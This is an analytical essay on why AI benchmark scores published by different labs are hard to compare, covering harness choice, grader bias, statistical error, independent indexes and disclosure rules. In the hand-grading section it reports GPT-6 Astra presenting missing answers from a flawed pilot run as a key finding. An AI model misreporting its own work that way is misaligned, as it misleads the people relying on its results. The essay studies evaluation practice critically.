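Labs have a reasonable case for quoting other developers' published scores. A developer knows which settings suit its model, and a competitor has little reason to spend weeks finding them. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier model, reported the more favorable of each rival's self-reported score and Meta's own rerun. On coding and agentic benchmarks, Meta preferred the self-reported scores. Tenten reports that Meta described its settings for other companies' models as a best effort when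 it evaluated Muse Spark 1.3. Marie agrees that quoting can be better than a badly tuned rerun, as long as the lab names the source and the test conditions are the same.

OpenAI's rerun of HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations with doctors, shows what can happen when a lab tests its rivals. All three Claude models scored lower than Anthropic had reported:

| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's rerun |
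|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, which is 2.5 points above the best Claude model in OpenAI's table but only 0.1 points above Anthropic's figure for Claude. Anthropic graded the answers with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI used GPT-5.4, which may explain much of the difference, since model graders tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. Neither figure is clearly right, though OpenAI's rerun has the advantage of using the same grader for every model.

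Quoting rivals' existing scores has a different weakness, which Marie calls asymmetry. The lab runs its new model in the latest harness and searches for good settings, but leaves its rivals' scores as they were. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026) describes a mild case, in which Google ran its own models on SWE-Bench Pro in an internal version of its Antigravity harness.

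FrontierCode is a clearer example. Its grader fails any patch that changes files outside the task, even if the change is helpful. Anthropic noticed that Fable 5.1 made more of these changes at higher effort and that an instruction to be brief reduced them, but it still reported scores with the official prompt. OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and "unrelated cleanup". It then compared Astra's 64.5% on the larger version of the benchmark with the 63.6% Anthropic had reported for Fable 5.1. OpenAI says the message resembles one in Codex and that it didn't optimize the wording for the test. Even so, the 0.9-point lead isn't evidence that Astra is better, because only Astra had instructions that help avoid the main mistake the grader penalizes.

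The version of the new model scored in the table may also differ from the one released. Meta's scores for Muse Spark 1.3 come from its "max" reasoning setting, which wasn't part of the initial release, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

### How large a gap must be

Even two models tested under identical conditions will get different scores by chance, partly because results vary from run to run. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, which found that the random seed, the container's resources and the way the runs were organized all materially affected the pass rate, with the model and harness unchanged.

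The rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the runs doesn't reduce it. Anthropic ran the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science at least ten times per model and still reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. On two-thirds of the tasks, any given model succeeded either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so running them again would add little information. A different set of 70 tasks could give quite a different score.

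Published standard errors don't always include both variation between runs and variation from the choice of tasks. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Anthropic reports a standard error of only 1.6 to 2 points. The usual formula gives that result if each of the 660 or 990 attempts counts as a separate task, so the figure appears to cover only variation between runs.

#### Comparing models task by task

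A paired comparison reduces the uncertainty from the choice of tasks by looking only at the tasks on which two models differ. Suppose that two models attempt the same n tasks once each. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first model solves, and c the number that only the second solves. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't affect the gap between their scores. Suppose one model solves 85 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks and the other solves 76, a gap of 8 percentage points. If the first model solves 10 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves only 1 that the first fails, the standard error is 2.8 points. The gap is 2.8 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. If those counts are instead 28 and 19, the gap is still 8 points, but the standard error is 6.0 points and the gap could easily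 be due to chance.

Launch tables report only total scores, so readers can't tell these two cases apart. A lab could fix this by publishing which tasks its model passed in each run.

#### Picking the best configuration

Choosing the best prompt or harness after seeing the results inflates a score, just as choosing the best effort level does, and the inflation grows with the number of configurations a lab tries. If the configurations are equally good and each one's average has a standard error of 2 points, the higher of two averages will typically be 1.1 points too high, and the highest of twenty will typically be 3.7 points too high.

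Labs commonly report the best score from several configurations, although they rarely report how many they tried. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* notes that Alibaba reported the better of two harnesses for Qwen3.8-Flash, and OpenAI's table uses the best effort level for each benchmark. Some of the gain is real if one configuration works better and customers can use it. To remove the part due to chance, a lab can choose the configuration with one set of runs and report the score from a new set.

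### The four DeepSWE scores

Most of the September scores are averages over several runs. If each came from a single run, the widest gap, 8.0 points between Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1, would be only 1.3 standard errors.

| Model | Score | Full runs | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 5, by Anthropic | not named |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 4 on Datacurve's leaderboard | mini-SWE-agent |
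| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 4 on Datacurve's leaderboard | mini-SWE-agent |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | unknown, by Meta | mini-SWE-agent |

The leaderboard's figure for Gemini is 73.8%, and its figure for Astra is the same as OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard's rules require each model to attempt all 113 tasks four times. An attempt that runs out of time or context counts as a failure, while one that ends in an infrastructure error is excluded. Tenten found that Meta's 75.4% wasn't on the leaderboard on September 4 and that Meta gave no margin of error for it.

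Four runs of 113 tasks make 452 attempts, and five make 565. Putting these counts into the standard error formula gives an upper limit on how much the averages could vary between runs on the same tasks. Datacurve seems to calculate its published margins the same way. For GPT-5.5's score of 70%, entrpi's *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* quotes ±4 points, and the formula gives ±4.2.

The table below shows each gap as a number of standard errors. It assumes that Meta also ran the benchmark four times.

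| Comparison | Gap (points) | One run each | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The order of the top three models could easily be due to chance. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those larger models, is only 1.0 point, or about a third of a standard error. The data better support Google's other claim, that the model scores similarly at a much lower cost.

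Fable 5.1, by contrast, trails Gemini and Astra by more than run-to-run variation would explain. Its gap to Muse Spark 1.3 is less certain, because it falls from 2.8 to 1.8 standard errors if Meta ran the benchmark only once.

But Anthropic's test conditions may explain much of the deficit. LLM Reference lists a DeepSWE score of 68.8% that Anthropic measured in July over five runs at maximum effort. The entry doesn't include the model's name, but the date fits Opus 5, which scored about 74% on Datacurve's leaderboard. If so, Opus 5 scored about 5 points lower in Anthropic's tests than in Datacurve's. Adding 5 points to Fable 5.1's score would bring it to about 72%, too close to the other models' scores to tell them apart. This adjustment is rough because the 5-point difference is only about 1.8 standard errors.

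Anthropic offers another explanation. It reviewed Fable 5.1's failed attempts and found that DeepSWE's tests had rejected some valid solutions that were more thorough than the task required, for example because they checked their inputs and raised errors. This is plausible, since other coding benchmarks often have the same fault, but Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it affected. Rival models may have lost points in the same way.

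### Is a 3-point gap enough?

Anthropic advises doubting leads of less than 3 points, based on estimates that moderate differences in computing resources changed scores by almost 2 points and that ordinary statistical uncertainty adds another 1 to 2.

Most launch tables understate the statistical uncertainty in their scores. At a score of 60%, a margin of ±2 points requires about 2,300 attempts, or 26 full runs of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On DeepSWE, two models that score around 74% over four runs each may have to differ by as much as 5.7 points for the gap to be statistically significant. For a 3-point gap to be significant, each model might need about 15 runs.

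The rule also doesn't account for differences in how labs handle failed runs or set up the task. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and web tasks, Anthropic's scores for two of its models were 3 to 4 points above the public leaderboard's. The difference arose because the leaderboard counts runs in which the harness produced nothing as failures. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5. The benchmark's maker, Databricks, measured 57.9% for Fable 5, which has the same weights. Anthropic supplied the documents as text, while Databricks supplied them as images.

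Three points is therefore better treated as a minimum. When scores come from different labs, a smaller gap is almost no evidence that one model is better, and a larger gap may not be strong evidence either. A gap of less than three points can be meaningful when one evaluator runs both models many times on the same large set of tasks and compares them task by task.

### Disclosure after September

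Some labs gave more detail about the DeepSWE scores they published in October and November, but the test conditions varied more. According to LLM Reference, Google ran Gemini 4 Argon in mini-SWE-agent at its highest thinking level and reported 77.9%. Moonshot used Claude Code and reported 75.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese company Meituan named its harness, sampling settings, context length and number of runs, and warned that scores it had measured itself were "indicative only". LLM Reference lists no harness for the highest score, Meta's 79.0% for Muse Wonder Full.

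Anthropic disclosed about as much for Claude Fable 5.2 in November as it had for Fable 5.1. The model averaged 74.3% on DeepSWE over five runs, again in a harness that Anthropic didn't name. Readers still can't tell whether it is better or worse on DeepSWE than Kimi K3.1 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is more informative, because the same lab ran both models five times. The gain of 6.9 points is about 2.6 standard errors, so Fable 5.2 is probably the better of the two on this benchmark, provided that Anthropic didn't change its test conditions.

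## Independent testing and combined indexes

When one outside tester runs every model, differences between the labs' test conditions no longer affect the comparison. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do this across many benchmarks. Scale AI publishes its SEAL leaderboards, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) keeps a public dashboard. Their results are usually better evidence than the table of scores a lab publishes at launch, but each tester makes its own choices about harness, effort, repeats and failed runs.

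### One tester, one protocol

The table compares three of these protocols, as described by Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and the Center for AI Safety.

| | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis | CAIS, on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every model | usually a simple harness, such as mini-SWE-agent | nine tests with fixed weights and scoring rules | Terminus 2, 8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task |
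| Effort | separate results for each level | separate results for each level | xhigh for OpenAI's models |
| Repeats | many runs on small tests (16 in one GPQA-Diamond result) | 1 to 5, depending on the test | not stated |
| Errors and refusals | reruns until almost no errors remain | counts a fallback model's answers and names it in the label | 100-minute limit per task |

Epoch AI also publishes a log of each run, with every exchange, the token counts and the scoring. Outsiders can use it to check a disputed score. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes only the logs for ten public questions, because the others would reveal the private questions.

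SEAL also uses one standard harness on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with it, according to Zhang and colleagues, and 51.4% on the CAIS dashboard. The 5.5-point gap is about two standard errors, so the different set-ups probably explain some of it. Although SEAL and CAIS each treat all models alike, SEAL's scores are no more comparable with CAIS's than one lab's scores are with another's.

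Testers also change their methods. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many scores rose when Epoch AI moved to version 2 of its set-up, with the models unchanged.

Independent scores are still subject to chance. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, and six of them, with between 40 and 132 tasks each, carry 70% of the weight. If every task were marked right or wrong and a model scored around 50% on each test, the choice of tasks alone would give the index a standard error of about 1.7 points. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

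Models tested under the same rules can still spend very different amounts. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at maximum effort, 52 at medium (the default) and 43 at low. At maximum effort, it used 54 million output tokens and cost $6.24 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points, but O’Shei (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that it used 275 million tokens and cost $26.54 per task. The 8-point lead is evidence that Fable 5.2 can do more, but it doesn't show which model would do better on a fixed budget.

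A single tester must also decide whether a fallback model's work counts toward the score of the model being tested. On Zapier's AutomationBench leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has a score of 31.4%, but 260 of the 657 tasks used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback after safety classifiers refused a step. The listed cost covers only Fable 5.1's share of the work. Zapier enabled Anthropic's default fallbacks for every request when it tested Fable 5.2, but for Opus 5.5 it enabled them only when rerunning refused tasks.

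### When independent rankings differ from the labs'

CAIS checked its SWE-Bench Pro setup by comparing its results with the scores OpenAI and Anthropic had published. It also ran the OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus 2 | CAIS, Codex | Lab's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
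| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the labs' own scores but trails it by 6.2 points, about 2.4 standard errors, in the shared harness.

The independent test undermines GPT-5.4's lead in the labs' figures, but it doesn't establish a clear lead for Opus 4.6. Terminus 2 offers only a command line, and all three OpenAI models scored 4 to 15 points lower in it than in Codex. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, Opus 4.6's lead shrinks to 2 points, which could easily be chance.

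In September 2026, OpenAI's launch table showed GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on several tests, including DeepSWE and FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis's index had the two models tied at 53 points, according to Improvado, a marketing-software company. Both results can be true because the index averages in other tests, but a reader of OpenAI's table would have expected Astra to lead. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that, at maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the index and Astra cost $1.67.

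Astra's score on the index has since risen from 53 to 57 without a new version of the model. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, which it has to do as the old ones saturate. After each replacement, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the tester reruns the old models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids that break by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles the way testing companies put students who sat different exams on one scale.

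The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The estimation has four steps.

1. Collect scores from many models on many benchmarks. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer.
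2. Start with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
3. Adjust all of these numbers together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values.
4. Fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the numbers mean nothing until someone sets reference points. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

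Two models can get comparable values without ever taking the same test, as long as other results connect them. Suppose the slope is 0.1 on every benchmark. An old model scores 50% on a medium test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, say 130. A newer model scores 88% on the same test, which puts it 20 points higher, at 150. If the newer model scores 50% on a hard test, that test's difficulty is also 150. A third model that has taken only the hard test and scores 73% there must be at about 160. It is 30 points above the old model, though the two have no test in common. (The real index requires at least four results per model, so that one odd score can't decide its place.)

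The same formula shows why saturated tests stop being informative. On the medium test, going from an ability of 130 to 140 raises the expected score from 50% to 73%, but going from 160 to 170 raises it only from 95% to 98%. On the hard test, going from 160 to 170 raises the expected score by 15 percentage points. The index can therefore keep rising after the medium test has saturated, and the medium test remains useful for placing older models.

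Real scores show the same spread. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index value of 142. It solved 78% of a set of competition problems and 19% of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers.

#### What the index inherits

Anything that raises a model's scores on every benchmark also raises its estimated ability on the index, even if the model is no more capable. Ho and colleagues combine Epoch AI's own runs with outside results, which generally come from different harnesses. In the example above, a harness that lifted a model from 50% to 55% on every test would raise its estimated ability by 2 points. A steeper slope would make the effect smaller. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores or optimize for particular benchmarks. Its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce selective reporting, because those results appear whether or not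 they flatter the model, but they do little about optimization for particular benchmarks.

The combined index also includes faulty tests. Its formula lets scores approach 100%, so a model that has reached a lower ceiling set by a faulty answer key will look less able than it is. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new and very hard benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

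The largest simplification in a combined index is reducing a model's ability to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the version that uses only software engineering benchmarks. For anyone choosing a coding model, the software engineering result challenges OpenAI's launch table more directly than the tie on Artificial Analysis's index does.

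A model's value can also change later, because each new result changes the joint fit. By late October, Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to the 166 given by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A gap of 2 points is thus no bigger than one model's change over a few weeks. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 2 points would mean tasks about a third longer. A difference of that size would matter, but the estimate is not precise enough to trust it.

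### Grading real work by hand

Most of the tests behind these indexes have answers that are easy to check. To test performance on work that is harder to check, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its researchers graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. The score is the share of those standards that a model's work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

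In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the first round. They stress that 65% is a failure, because a manager would have sent every one of those tasks back. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic grader that checked only whether the report contained a finding could have passed it.

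The November round included two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. But Hong (2026) compared their work by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

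One plausible reason for the difference is that the index gives more weight to clearly defined problems. Hong and colleagues had found in October that models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that require judgment. Two models that are equally good at coding and data analysis could still differ widely on the judgment tasks.

The sample is small, though. If the November round also had 11 tasks, a 17-point average gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-task gaps was below about 25 points. With such varied tasks, it could easily be higher. The tasks also come from a single research organization, whose staff graded the results.

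Another independent test puts the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. However, they considered Astra bad at software engineering. OpenAI claimed that the model beats Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch AI's result is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's claim holds for all professional work, but it isn't enough to show that Fable 5.2 is better overall.

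Human grading doesn't remove the other sources of variation either. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which people also grade, rose from 4.17% to 15.8% when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) added Claude Fable 5. But CAIS had also paired the newer models with stronger harnesses, so the increase isn't due to the model alone.

Epoch AI also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This keeps the test difficult, but a flat average can then hide progress.

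Hand grading is slow, and few organizations have the resources to do it for every release. An essay from Epoch AI suggests using judges who already evaluate human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Scientific conferences, law reviews and writing contests could judge AI submissions in a similar way. Their verdicts would be harder to compare over time than test scores, but also harder for a lab to tune a model to.

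### Disclosure rules

Independent testers can't cover every benchmark, so readers will keep relying on scores from labs. Zhang and colleagues want each agentic score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the environment and its limits, the tools, how the harness manages context, the retry rules, what it logs, how it checks the model's work, and what the agent may do. They don't ask everyone to use the same harness. For comparing models, they accept either one fixed harness or a grid in which several models each run in several harnesses.

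They tested each of three models with each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each figure is the average of two runs.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model comes first in one of the three columns. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in the scores as changing the model.

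The gains from a better harness, 8.5 to 13 points, are too large to be chance. The ratio of 7.8 is less reliable. The researchers picked models with similar leaderboard scores, and the minimal harness had no retries or error recovery. Both choices push the ratio up. The differences between models may also be mostly noise. In Liu and Han's experiment, a rerun changed the outcome of about 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, three equally good models would show an average variance of about 2.2 in this design, and the observed figure is 2.4. The changes in first place could therefore be chance. The grid supports the case for disclosing the harness, since a reader who didn't know which one was used could mistake a 10-point harness effect for a better model. But it doesn't show that harnesses reorder models as often as the table suggests.

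Zhang and colleagues accept the objection that separating a model from its harness is artificial for deployed products, since customers use the two together. But they argue that a leaderboard used to rank models has to separate them, or at least name the harness.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to state the test's purpose, document the method, specify the system and its configuration, and report uncertainty and possible errors. It also advises withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. This can conflict with the other advice, because keeping test questions private makes it harder for outsiders to check the score.

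Labs and benchmark makers comply unevenly. ARC Prize labels its results from two harnesses separately, and Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard around a standardized harness. Google and Moonshot named the harness for their autumn DeepSWE scores, but Anthropic didn't. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because their makers hadn't provided enough information.

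### Ranking models and assessing danger

Labs and governments also use test scores to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, for instance in hacking or biology. *The Shift to Agentic Evaluation* separates three purposes that need different setups: comparing models, finding the most a model can do, and testing its safeguards. It recommends using the strongest credible harness for the second purpose.

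If a simple harness takes 10 points off every model's score, the ranking stays the same. But if a safety rule applies at 50%, the same harness can hide that a model has reached that threshold. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% on SWE-Bench Pro in the harness that CAIS used for its dashboard and 52.1% in Codex. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but if a hacking test produced the same two scores, the lower one would wrongly suggest that the rule didn't apply.

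Whether to test a model with its safeguards on also depends on the purpose. A customer comparing products should count refusals, because they affect the work. Someone assessing what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights needs results with the safeguards off. Fable 5's score on a cybersecurity test would understate that risk, since Mythos 5 has the same weights and fewer restrictions. Outside testers often can't access the less restricted version, so they may be unable to run the test that matters most.

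Trying many harnesses and reporting the best result is also more defensible in a risk assessment than in a ranking, where it favors whoever tried the most harnesses. A risk evaluator wants to know whether any practical set-up works, and can rule out luck by repeating the successful set-up on new tasks.

OpenAI agrees in its guidance on outside evaluations that results depend on the harness as well as the model, and it has chosen different harnesses for different purposes. On ARC-AGI-3, it argued that its models should be tested with its own settings. When it compared how often GPT-6 Astra and rival models caused unintended harm while operating a computer, it used a generic harness "for a fair comparison" and left out protections that its customers normally have. That is a reasonable way to compare the models' own behavior. A regulator would need two further tests, one with the normal protections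 to estimate the risk from the product, and one with the strongest available harness to estimate the risk from the model when skilled people use it.
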